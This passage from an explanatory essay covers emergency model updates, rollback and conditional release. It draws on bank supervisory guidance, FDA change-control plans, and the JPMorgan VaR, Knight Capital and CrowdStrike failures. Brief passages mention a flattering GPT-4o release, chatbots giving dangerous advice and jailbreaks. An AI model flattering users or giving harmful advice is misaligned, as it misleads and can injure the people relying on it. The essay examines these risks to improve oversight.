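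Some harm is also immediate and permanent. A chatbot might persuade someone to stop taking an essential medicine, and a model that operates other software can delete files or send money within seconds. Rolling back the update protects later users but does not help people already harmed. Reducing T from a day to an hour achieves little if most of the damage happens in the first few minutes.

Other faults appear too late for a quick rollback. A lender that loosens its credit model today may not see the extra defaults until next year. It can watch for early signs such as missed first payments, but the decision to roll back then depends on how well those signs predict later losses. Even with ChatGPT's goblin habit, OpenAI took about four months to trace the cause.

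Rolling back is most awkward in an emergency, because the old version is often the one that was failing. Undoing the fix then brings back the original fault, such as a security hole. This may still be right if the fix is worse than the fault, but rolling back can also do further damage. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital increased its losses by removing new code in the middle of a failure.

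Operators may also overestimate how smoothly a rollback will go. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40% of respondents tested disaster recovery on their live systems at least once a year. An operator that relies on rollback needs to keep the earlier model ready to run and practise restoring it, along with any prompts, classifiers and settings that have changed since.

### How often delay is dangerous

The formula assumes that the operator knows h, the harm that continues while it waits. People who declare an emergency may overestimate h, and computer security is one of the few fields with data to check this. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck estimated that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws. At that rate, an operator that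 rushed out a patch for every flaw would make about 70 urgent changes for each flaw that attackers exploited.

For a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, h is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its probability. Suppose the 10 units an hour in the earlier example had a 1.4% chance of occurring. A 24-hour delay would then cause about 3.4 units of expected harm instead of 240, and waiting would be better unless the operator could detect and revert a regression within about 20 minutes.

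This average is a poor guide to the risk from a particular flaw, because attackers prefer widely used products and weaknesses that are easy to exploit. They also sometimes strike before a patch exists. The 1.4% leaves out undetected attacks, and it might be higher if operators patched more slowly. The average is a good reason to sort flaws by risk before declaring an emergency, but it no longer matters once attacks have begun.

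There is no comparable figure for faults in AI models. Jailbreaks are the closest equivalent because they do harm only when someone uses them. But a model that gives bad advice can hurt ordinary users from the moment of release, so exploitation rates probably understate the urgency of fixing it.

When a company hurries because a rival has released a better model, however, h is mostly the company's own lost revenue, while users bear much of g. The company can still use the formula, but the answer then depends on how much revenue it considers equal to an injury to someone else.

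## The case for conditional release under limits

Conditional release is a compromise between validating a fix first and releasing it immediately. Its supporters accept that it is sometimes right to use a fix before validation is complete, provided that someone declares the exception, limits it, monitors it and ends it by a set date.

Suppose a pandemic makes a bank's credit model useless. The developers build a replacement in a week, but the validators need two months. The bank might use the new model immediately for up to 2,000 loans of at most $5,000 each and have staff decide on all other applications. The bank would then risk no more than $10 million on the model's decisions before validation. Someone outside the development team would check for missed first payments every week. If the validators had not finished after 60 days, staff would go back to assessing every application.

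This approach is most developed in banking, where firms use models to approve loans, value investments and work out how much capital they need.

### What US bank supervisors advise

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced the guidance on models that banks had used for 15 years. The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2 for short. It divides validation into three components:

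- Conceptual soundness: whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense.
- Outcomes analysis: how the model's outputs compare with what later happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

The parts of model validation take very different amounts of time. An expert may be able to review a credit model's design in a few days, but the defaults needed for outcomes analysis come later. A conditional release therefore tends to postpone much of that analysis and rely on monitoring in the meantime. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) recommended "early warning" measures for models with long forecast horizons, starting very shortly after introduction. The agencies added that these measures could not replace the slower comparison with real outcomes.

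The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", the critical review of a model by objective experts. According to SR 26-2, these experts need relevant skills, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. OpenAI's testers who doubted the flattering GPT-4o had the skills but lacked the standing to get it changed. In a conditional release, the experts need that standing for longer, because they may have to withdraw a model that people have started to depend on.

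How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a bank's decisions depend on the model's output, and the bank can measure this by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose matters because some uses, such as meeting regulatory requirements, are riskier than others. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch for signs that it has become more important. By this standard, even a one-sentence edit to ChatGPT's system prompt would be highly material.

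Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that "an urgent business need" may make earlier use necessary. In that case, they say, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

### What the agencies changed from 2011

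The 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 covered cases where a bank could not validate a model before using it, for example because it had too little data, and let risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions to the usual procedure. It did not mention urgency as a reason for early use.

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for early use | Validation is not feasible, or control staff grant a temporary exception | Certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
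| Who may allow it | Risk-control staff | Not specified |
| Limits | Limits on use and other compensating controls | Controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring |
| Deadline | Timelines for completing validation | None mentioned |
| Whom to inform | Users, senior management and other relevant parties | Relevant stakeholders |
| Record | The model inventory lists exceptions to policy | Documentation can help to track exceptions |
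| Internal audit | Tests whether validations are timely | Evaluates whether practices are rigorous and effective |

The new guidance is more open about urgency, but it no longer mentions a deadline. The phrase "before validation is completed" implies that the bank will eventually finish validation, but a bank could follow the passage closely without ever setting a date. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), written by the consultancy CRA for its clients, restores the deadline. It recommends that early use be infrequent and come with documented limitations, temporary restrictions, closer monitoring, notice to those affected and a "time-bound remediation plan". CRA has an interest in recommending this kind of work because it sells help with it, but its version is closer than the official one to what supporters of conditional release have in mind.

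A second difference matters more for emergency updates because most of them alter a model already in use. In 2011 the agencies advised banks to validate material changes in a model's structure or technique, and all redevelopment, before putting them into effect. SR 26-2 has no equivalent sentence. It says the timing of validation varies with several factors, including how often and how much a bank changes the model.

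The older guidance also described how a bank can test an adjusted model by running it alongside the original and comparing both sets of forecasts with actual outcomes. If the adjusted version does no better, the bank probably needs to make further changes before switching. This resembles the answer-by-answer comparison that can reveal negative flips in a language model, but a bank has to wait for the outcomes.

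The 2026 guidance also defines a model more narrowly, leaving out simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules that do not rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. In a crisis, a bank's quickest fix may be a rough correction in a spreadsheet, such as adding two percentage points to every predicted default rate. SR 26-2 mentions such corrections, called overlays, as a possible response when a model stops performing well, but a bank might decide that the spreadsheet itself falls outside the guidance. In 2011, by contrast, the agencies warned that user-built spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk".

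### Where the US guidance stops

SR 26-2 is advice, and the OCC (2026) announced that a bank would face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or causes "unsafe or unsound practices", but an overdue validation is not automatically either.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also suit smaller banks that use many complex models. The FDIC's version (2024) of the older guidance had a much lower threshold. The agency did not expect that guidance to apply to banks it supervised with less than $1 billion in assets, unless their model use was significant, complex or unusually risky.

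The agencies also left out generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. They described both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance on urgent use therefore covers a conventional model that predicts defaults but not a chatbot that advises borrowers. It also does not apply when OpenAI changes ChatGPT, which falls under newer rules for frontier AI.

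In April 2026, the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, CRA still described the request as planned. The OCC's list of 2026 bulletins, which runs to 2 December, includes requests for comment on other subjects but not this one, so the agencies do not appear to have issued the request.

In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its bank examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI and uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework bases the strength of controls more on what could go wrong and how much freedom a system has than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

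Several suggestions in the OCC's supervisory framework for banks would help with an emergency update. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after a material change and record which actions the system can take and when staff should review or suspend it. For riskier uses, the bank may also test in advance how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure. However, the framework sets no requirements or even expectations for banks, and the OCC mostly describes what they "may" do.

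The passage on urgent use does not address updates that a vendor makes without telling the bank. A bank often buys its language model from a vendor that can update the model at any time. The OCC suggests adapting the frequency and scope of checks for models that change continuously, but a bank cannot declare an exception for an emergency update it does not know about. It would need a contract requiring the vendor to give notice, or a way to stay on the old version until it had tested the new one.

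### Stricter rules in Britain and in IT

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, deals with exceptions more fully in its supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A bank must define in advance which exceptions it will allow, such as using a model that the responsible body has not approved or continuing to use one that keeps missing its performance targets. The PRA expects exceptions for unapproved models to be temporary and supported by senior management, and it expects the bank to adjust the model's output to account for the added uncertainty.

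The PRA calls these corrections post-model adjustments. Suppose a new credit model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, but nobody has tested it in a recession. The bank might assume 6% until it has better evidence. On $1 billion of loans, with half the money lost in each default, this would raise expected losses from $20 million to $30 million. An adjustment can be quick and cautious, but it can also hide a broken model for years. The PRA therefore expects banks to have adjustments independently reviewed, and to validate and repair the model if they use an adjustment for a long time.

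IT departments have long had a similar procedure for urgent software changes. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, separates emergency changes from normal ones. A smaller group, which can meet at short notice, approves emergency changes more quickly but still before release. The team tests the change as far as time allows, and the full records and review follow afterwards.

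A version of this is law for financial firms in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and detailed rules adopted by the European Commission under it in 2024 require firms to have safeguards for emergency changes. Firms must also document, reassess and approve each emergency change after making it, including patches and workarounds. The people who approve changes must be independent of those who request or make them, and the firm must have a procedure for abandoning or reversing a change that fails.

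These rules are stronger than SR 26-2 because they are binding and require someone to review the decision later. However, they set no fixed deadline for this review, and the reviewers may be under pressure to approve a change that customers already use. An IT department can also confirm that a patched model runs reliably, keeps data secure and has complete records without noticing that its answers have become worse, so an operator that borrows this procedure for an AI model would have to add tests of the model's behaviour.

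### Approving a kind of change in advance

ITIL also has a category for routine, low-risk changes that a team can make without new approval each time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed a more demanding version of this idea for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device has to ask the FDA to review it again. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

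The FDA's final guidance on AI devices, published in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a modification protocol, which covers the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release and monitor the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

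The FDA illustrated the idea in a 2019 discussion paper with hypothetical software for intensive care. The software analyses signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If a retrained version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it. But to claim that the new version can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new review, because the plan did not cover that use.

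The bank guidance saves time by letting a bank use a model before finishing validation, whereas the medical manufacturer still completes its tests before every release and avoids only the wait for the regulator. Deciding on the tests early also prevents anyone from lowering the passing mark to suit a particular update when a deadline is close.

An AI developer could prepare a similar plan for its own emergencies. For example, it might approve in advance any change to a safety classifier's threshold, as long as the system still refused every request in a fixed set of dangerous ones and no more than 1% of a set of harmless ones. The developer should base advance approval on test results like these, not on the size of the change.

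Advance approval only helps with problems the operator has foreseen. A developer can expect new jailbreaks and prepare for them, but it is less likely to have a plan for a model that starts flattering its users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it needed one. An unforeseen regime change could also make the agreed tests a poor guide, because the test data would predate the change. In such cases the operator must again decide under pressure and rely on limits.

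### Whether temporary exceptions end

Critics of conditional release argue that temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. Once the fix is in use and nothing has visibly gone wrong, developers move on to other work and finishing the validation seems less urgent. The people who want the release may also choose its limits, and they have a reason to choose loose ones. If both happen, the conditions add paperwork without making the release any safer.

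In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC observed that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them, and may think the risk is low simply because the results look favourable. A lender whose unvalidated model approves more loans will probably see higher revenue long before it sees the defaults. The agencies also warned that cautious adjustments can discourage a bank from improving the underlying model, so they said caution does not excuse leaving a model unrepaired.

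In 2012, JPMorgan approved a value-at-risk model on the condition of improvements that it did not finish. It is hard to tell how common such cases are, because US examiners' findings about individual banks are generally confidential. Outsiders cannot count overdue validations or compare banks that set deadlines with banks that do not. The evidence for conditional release therefore consists mostly of regulators' recommendations, and shows little about how well banks follow them.

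The earlier numerical example shows how much the outcome depends on finishing validation. Suppose the operator releases the fix at once, under limits that reduce a regression's harm from 100 units an hour to 30. The limits themselves cause 2 units of harm an hour because some users lose features they need. Validation again takes 24 hours and catches two-thirds of regressions, and the operator then lifts the limits. A regression that validation misses continues until hour 72.

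| What the operator does | Expected harm from a regression | Harm from the old fault or the limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates for 24 hours, then releases | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Releases under limits and validates within 24 hours | 348 | 48 | 396 |
| Releases under limits, then lifts them after 24 hours without validating | 828 | 48 | 876 |
| Releases to everyone with no limits | 1,080 | 0 | 1,080 |

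Conditional release is the best of these options if the operator finishes validation, but worse than waiting if the operator lifts the limits without validating. Keeping the limits indefinitely is not a good option either. With no validation, the total would be 468 units after 72 hours, and the limits would add 2 more every hour, taking it past 600 after a little less than six days.

The example also shows why the limits have to reduce the harm from a regression. If they didn't, and placed no burden on users, the total would be 600, the same as waiting. Limiting a chatbot update to paying customers, for instance, exposes fewer people but does little to protect those who are exposed. Blocking the model from sending money or deleting files would protect them more, because those actions are hard to reverse.

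Separating the people who want the release from those who set its limits should help. Under the 2011 guidance, control staff could grant exceptions and restrict a model's use, and internal auditors checked whether validations were on time. SR 26-2 still advises banks to define responsibilities clearly and deal with conflicts of interest, but does not specify who may approve early use. It also gives banks more flexibility in how they organise validation, on the grounds that the quality of a review matters more than the organisation chart. This flexibility is reasonable for routine work, but in an emergency it makes choosing a sympathetic reviewer easier for an impatient manager.

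Pressure from outside the bank may be weakening too. In August 2026, the OCC finalised a rule on "matters requiring attention", its term for formal criticisms that a bank must address. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue such criticism, because she fears they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Banks may still keep their own deadlines, since a bad model can lose them a lot of money, but they have less reason to do so when customers bear the losses.

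An automatic expiry date would be a better safeguard than a reminder to finish the work. In the lending example, the model stops making decisions after 60 days unless the validators approve it, so people who want to keep using it have a reason to get the validation done. Neither version of the US guidance includes this. The 2011 version recommends timelines but does not specify what should happen when a bank misses one. Automatic expiry also requires a fallback, and a bank that has already dismissed the staff who used to assess loans will find it very hard to let the model expire.

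## Retraining financial models when conditions change

A deadline for validating a new model only helps if the validators can meet it. Just after conditions change, they may be unable to, because there are few outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. People who favour quick release can argue that waiting another fortnight adds almost no evidence, while those who favour full validation can reply that a bank should not rely on a model it cannot test. Finance is a good place to examine this dispute because banks use tests with known error rates.

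### Old data mislead and new data are few

Banks measure trading risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a set percentage of days. If a portfolio's one-day 99% VaR is $23 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. A simple way to estimate this figure is to apply the market movements of each of the past 500 trading days to today's portfolio, then find the loss that the portfolio would have exceeded on only five of those days.

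Suppose the daily results of a bank's portfolio follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10 million, which gives a 99% VaR of $23.3 million. A crisis then doubles the standard deviation, so the correct VaR is now $46.5 million, and the bank will lose more than the old figure about one day in eight. After 20 trading days, the bank re-estimates its model on the latest 500 days. Only 4% of those days come from the crisis, so the VaR rises only to about $25 million.

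If the bank instead discards the 480 calm days, there is an 82% chance (0.99^20) that none of the losses on the 20 new days reached the true VaR, so even the month's worst loss would usually underestimate it. The bank could make a better estimate from so few observations by assuming that losses follow a particular distribution, but the crisis may have changed that distribution too.

### What a backtest can establish

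The usual check on a VaR model is a backtest, which counts breaches, the days when the loss was larger than the VaR. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out a standard version that covers 250 trading days, about a year. A correct 99% model should have two or three breaches in that period.

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more breaches, they would have a 10.8% chance of rejecting a correct model, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. They would also have a 43.9% chance of accepting a model that covers only 98% of days and so has twice as many breaches as it should. A month of data is much less informative.

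| Share of days the model really covers | Chance of five or more breaches in 250 days | Chance of at least one breach in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 10.8% | 18% |
| 98% | 56.1% | 33% |
| 97% | 87.2% | 46% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 64% |

Suppose a validator thinks a new model is equally likely to cover losses on 99% or 98% of days. After a month of 20 trading days without a breach, the validator should lower the probability of 98% coverage only from 50% to 45%. After a month with at least one breach, the validator should raise it from 50% to 65%. These figures hold only if a breach on one day does not make another more likely on the next. Bad days tend to come together in a crisis, so 20 days of data may be even less informative.

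A one-month backtest is often long enough to reject a badly outdated model, but too short to show that its replacement is accurate. In the earlier example, the bank's outdated model has a 72% chance of at least two breaches in 20 days, compared with 1.7% for a correct model.

Banks also have to decide which losses to count. Fee income can hide a trading loss that the model should have predicted, and trades made during the day can cause losses outside the model's scope. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has banks run the test on both their actual results and the results they would have had with unchanged positions, then use the higher number of breaches.

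### JPMorgan's new VaR model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios contained credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. According to documents in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio's positions grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

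The office had reasons to want a new model. A lower VaR gives traders room to take larger positions, and in December 2011 staff estimated that several model changes would together cut the portfolio's risk-weighted assets by $7 billion. Regulators use risk-weighted assets to calculate how much capital a bank must hold.

In January 2012, the office's VaR rose enough to put both the office and the whole bank over their limits. An email about the breach attributed the increase to positions that traders had recently added, so the existing model may have correctly measured a real rise in risk. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary exception to the bank-wide limit. Meanwhile, the office was seeking approval for a model that would lower its VaR.

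Both traders and risk managers pressed for approval. On 23 January, a trader told the model's developer, who reported to him, to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation. The office's head of market risk and a colleague also contacted the validators regularly in the last two weeks of the month. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013) takes these details from the report of the bank's own task force, which it quotes at length. The task force found some evidence that the validators had hurried because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

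The validators had noticed some of those flaws. In their draft review, they called the calculation "error prone" because staff did it by hand in spreadsheets. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's description of this process, which involved copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another. The validators asked the office to re-examine its data quality and to check prices on days when its sources disagreed widely, but in the same document they told it to go ahead with the new model. The bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation.

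Based on figures for 18 January, staff expected the new model to cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. For 26 January, they estimated about $76 million under the new model, compared with more than $115 million under the old one. One of them wrote that the limit problems should therefore end the following Monday. When the bank adopted the model for its 27 January figures, its total VaR fell by $53 million in a day to $108 million, below the limit of $125 million.

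An employee who reported to the model's developer then ran it each day. On 10 April, the portfolio lost about $400 million. This was more than five times the whole office's estimated VaR in late January, although the portfolio had grown since then. A spreadsheet error left the loss out of the VaR calculation. Staff elsewhere in the bank noticed, and the office quickly corrected the figure. However, the office treated the error as a one-off and did not investigate further.

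In May, the bank went back to the old model, which gave the office an average VaR of $129 million for the first quarter, almost twice the new model's figure. Reviewers also found an error in how the new model measured changes in hazard rates, which express how likely a borrower is to default. The developer had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

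Intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet gave 20% instead of the intended 40%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not tell when the error began, whether it affected every contract, or how much it lowered the VaR. Some contracts also traded so rarely that the model received the same price for several days in a row, which made them look less volatile than they were.

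By the end of March, the portfolio's positions had reached $157 billion. The bank reported a $4.4 billion loss on the office's trading in its second-quarter results, and the total for the year was more than $6.2 billion, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. By 2013, the bank had used at least four models for the portfolio in little more than a year.

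The faulty model only partly explains the loss. The office had also been over a separate limit, on its sensitivity to credit prices, since mid-January, and kept trading. In March, another of the bank's models estimated the portfolio's potential loss at about $6 billion, and an employee wrote that the numbers "look like garbage". The bank might also have ignored an accurate VaR, but the lower one removed an obstacle that had required the chief executive's approval to overcome.

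The case is better evidence about who controls a model change. The people who wanted the change gained from a lower risk figure, and they questioned the measures that showed high risk more than the one that showed low risk. The task force's report is management's account, and JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) acknowledges that regulators might draw different conclusions. However, the emails that the Senate published support the report on the pressure and the validators' warnings. The bank's board later accepted recommendations for more systematic reporting on model approval and clearer expectations about the independence of risk staff.

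The case also suggests that validation is useful even when new data are scarce. Someone outside the office could have found the wrong formula without a year of market results, by rebuilding the calculation from the developer's description and comparing the answers. The repeated prices were in the data from the beginning. A bank can check the arithmetic, the inputs and the reason for a sudden fall in reported risk before it has any outcomes to study.

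### Credit models in the pandemic

In 2020, the pandemic disrupted credit models at banks around the world at the same time. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to almost 15% in April. Models trained on earlier recessions, when defaults rose with unemployment, predicted heavy losses. But governments sent money to households, lenders let borrowers pause their payments, and missed payments on many consumer loans fell. In a Bank of England survey that year, about a third of banks said the pandemic had made their machine learning models perform worse.

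Retraining on the new data could have made matters worse. A borrower on a payment holiday could look the same in the records as one who was paying comfortably. A model trained on those records might learn that mass unemployment has little effect on defaults, then underestimate them once the support ended.

Many banks kept their models and added manual corrections called overlays. For example, a bank might set aside extra money to cover losses on loans to hotels and airlines because its model could not represent a travel ban. The size of an overlay depends on the judgement of the people who choose it.

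Recalibration, a more systematic correction, keeps the model's ranking of borrowers and changes the overall level of its predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of typical borrowers will default, but the bank now expects 4%. That roughly doubles the odds of default, from 2:98 to 4:96. Applying the same change in odds to every borrower moves a safe one from 1% to 2% and a risky one from 10% to about 18.5%. The bank has to estimate only one new number, which takes far less data than retraining the whole model. But recalibration can't correct the ranking. In 2020, for example, an airline pilot with an excellent credit record may suddenly have been a greater risk than a supermarket worker with an average one.

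Banks rarely publish details of how they validated these changes, so it is harder to establish how much they shortened that work. Supervisors did relax some of their own demands. The European Central Bank (ECB) gave banks six more months to fix problems it had found in their internal models. A June 2020 amendment to EU capital rules also let supervisors disregard VaR breaches in 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model. This was reasonable, since even a well-built model will have breaches when markets change abruptly. But supervisors had to decide which breaches resulted from faults in the model, and they could not determine that from the number of breaches alone.

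Later reviews found that many overlays were too crude and lasted too long. In December 2020, the ECB wrote to banks' chief executives that some banks were falling short in identifying and measuring credit risk. By the time of its 2024 report, *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks*, banks were also using overlays for risks such as energy prices and geopolitical conflict. The ECB criticised "umbrella" overlays, in which a bank adds one lump sum without working out which borrowers it is for. Its reviews dealt mainly with how banks chose and governed overlays, so they are weak evidence on whether retrained models would have predicted losses better.

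### How much old data to keep

Economists call this kind of abrupt change a structural break. *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) showed that forecasters can often do better by keeping some data from before the break. Old data bias a forecast towards conditions that no longer hold, but a forecast based on only a few new observations is erratic. Keeping some old data helps when the reduction in random error outweighs the bias.

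A simple case shows how the balance works. Suppose a bank knows the old default rate precisely and has a rough estimate of the new one. It gives the old rate a weight of w and the new estimate a weight of 1 − w. If d is the true difference between the two rates and v is the variance of the new estimate, the expected squared error is

w² × d² + (1 − w)² × v

The weight that makes this smallest is

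w = v / (v + d²)

Suppose the default rate has risen from 2% to 4%, and the bank has seen the results of 200 loans since the change. The formula gives the old rate a weight of about 32%. The typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the bank uses only the new loans and 2 if it uses only the old rate. With 2,000 new loans, that weight drops to about 5%.

The formula requires d, which the bank is trying to find out. *Optimal forecasts in the presence of structural breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives weights for more general cases and proposes a version for forecasters who are unsure when the break happened. Another approach is to average forecasts that use different amounts of history. These methods reduce the damage from a wrong guess about the break, but they cannot supply information that does not yet exist.

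The estimate with the smallest average error may not be the safest. In the example, the combined estimate averages about 3.4% when the true rate is 4%, so the bank would tend to set aside too little money. A cautious bank might accept a larger average error in exchange for a lower chance of underestimating its losses.

Choosing when to retrain involves a similar balance. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes a method that compares the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping an outdated model, and treats retraining mainly as a computing expense. In an emergency, a bank would also have to consider the risk that the new model has faults nobody has had time to notice, which makes waiting for more data more attractive.

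### Keeping the old model and overriding its output

When conditions change, a bank has options besides using an outdated model as it is or switching to an untested one. It can keep the old model and correct its results, or restrict what the model decides. For instance, a lender might have staff review every application from the industries a crisis has hit hardest, while the model handles the rest.

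Bank capital rules already contain a correction of this kind. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision multiplies the capital requirement from a bank's own models by 1.5 if the backtest has four breaches or fewer, by 1.7 if it has five, and by 2 if it has ten or more. Five breaches in 250 days imply coverage of 98%, and under a normal distribution a bank would have to increase its VaR by about 13% to restore 99% coverage, which is almost exactly the increase from 1.5 to 1.7. The Committee notes that a larger increase may be necessary when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

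The multiplier has two advantages over an overlay that managers invent during a crisis. Supervisors fixed its size in advance, so nobody can choose a convenient number under pressure. It also only makes the requirement stricter, whereas the office at JPMorgan responded to a breached limit by adopting a model that produced lower risk estimates.

A bank could apply the same principle to emergency retraining by using whichever model gives the higher risk estimate until it has validated the new one. Under this rule, JPMorgan's office would have had to report more than $115 million for 26 January 2012 instead of $76 million, and its traders would have had to reduce their positions or ask openly for a higher limit. If the new model had turned out to be right, the bank would have lost some profit for a few months.

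This principle works less well in lending, because a bank that always uses the more pessimistic of two credit models will refuse loans to people who could have repaid them. A correction can also be wrong in the same way as a new model, and the bank has no more data to test it with. The main advantage of a correction is that reviewers can easily understand and challenge it. A reviewer can ask in an afternoon why the bank added two percentage points to the default rate of every hotel, but might need weeks to work out why a retrained model had done so.

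## Urgent software changes that failed

Banks keep most of their failed model changes confidential, but software companies often publish detailed accounts of their worst outages. These accounts are useful for judging whether changes fail because they are hurried or because the firm has a permanent fast lane, a release route with lighter checks that staff use every day, even when nothing is urgent. The firm should slow down in emergencies if haste is the problem, but this will achieve little if the problem is the fast lane, because most of the releases that use it are routine.

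### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was preparing for the 1 August opening of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The software that sent Knight's orders to exchanges still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

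From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days. This resembled a staged rollout, but Knight could learn little from it because the programme was not yet open to customer orders. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the technician's work.

On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same orders activated Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Engineers looked for the cause while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused orders to activate Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

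Under the five-way scheme, most of the checks that could have prevented this count as missing. Knight did not require a second person to review an installation, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have averted the failure. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for releasing code, but the group responsible for this system did not. An internal system also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so they count as a missing check rather than an overruled warning.

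The deadline may have contributed, but the order does not describe Knight skipping any of its usual checks to meet it. The firm's controls had also failed in October 2011, when there was no launch date to meet. Staff accidentally left test data in a live trading system, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to such incidents by preventing only the exact problem that had occurred.

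According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software. The consultant was to report to the company and the SEC's staff. Knight had already merged with another trading firm by then, so outsiders have little evidence on whether its releases became safer.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release routes. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the software, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faster route was for descriptions of new attack methods, which CrowdStrike called Rapid Response Content.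 An automated validator checked each of these updates, and CrowdStrike then released it without a staged rollout.

The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike released software that could detect a new group of attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this feature listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they all used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never looked up the missing value. The four updates CrowdStrike released for the feature in March and April also worked.

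On 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update that required a particular value for the 21st input. The update passed validation because the validator was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 inputs. When the software tried to read the missing 21st value, Windows crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online.

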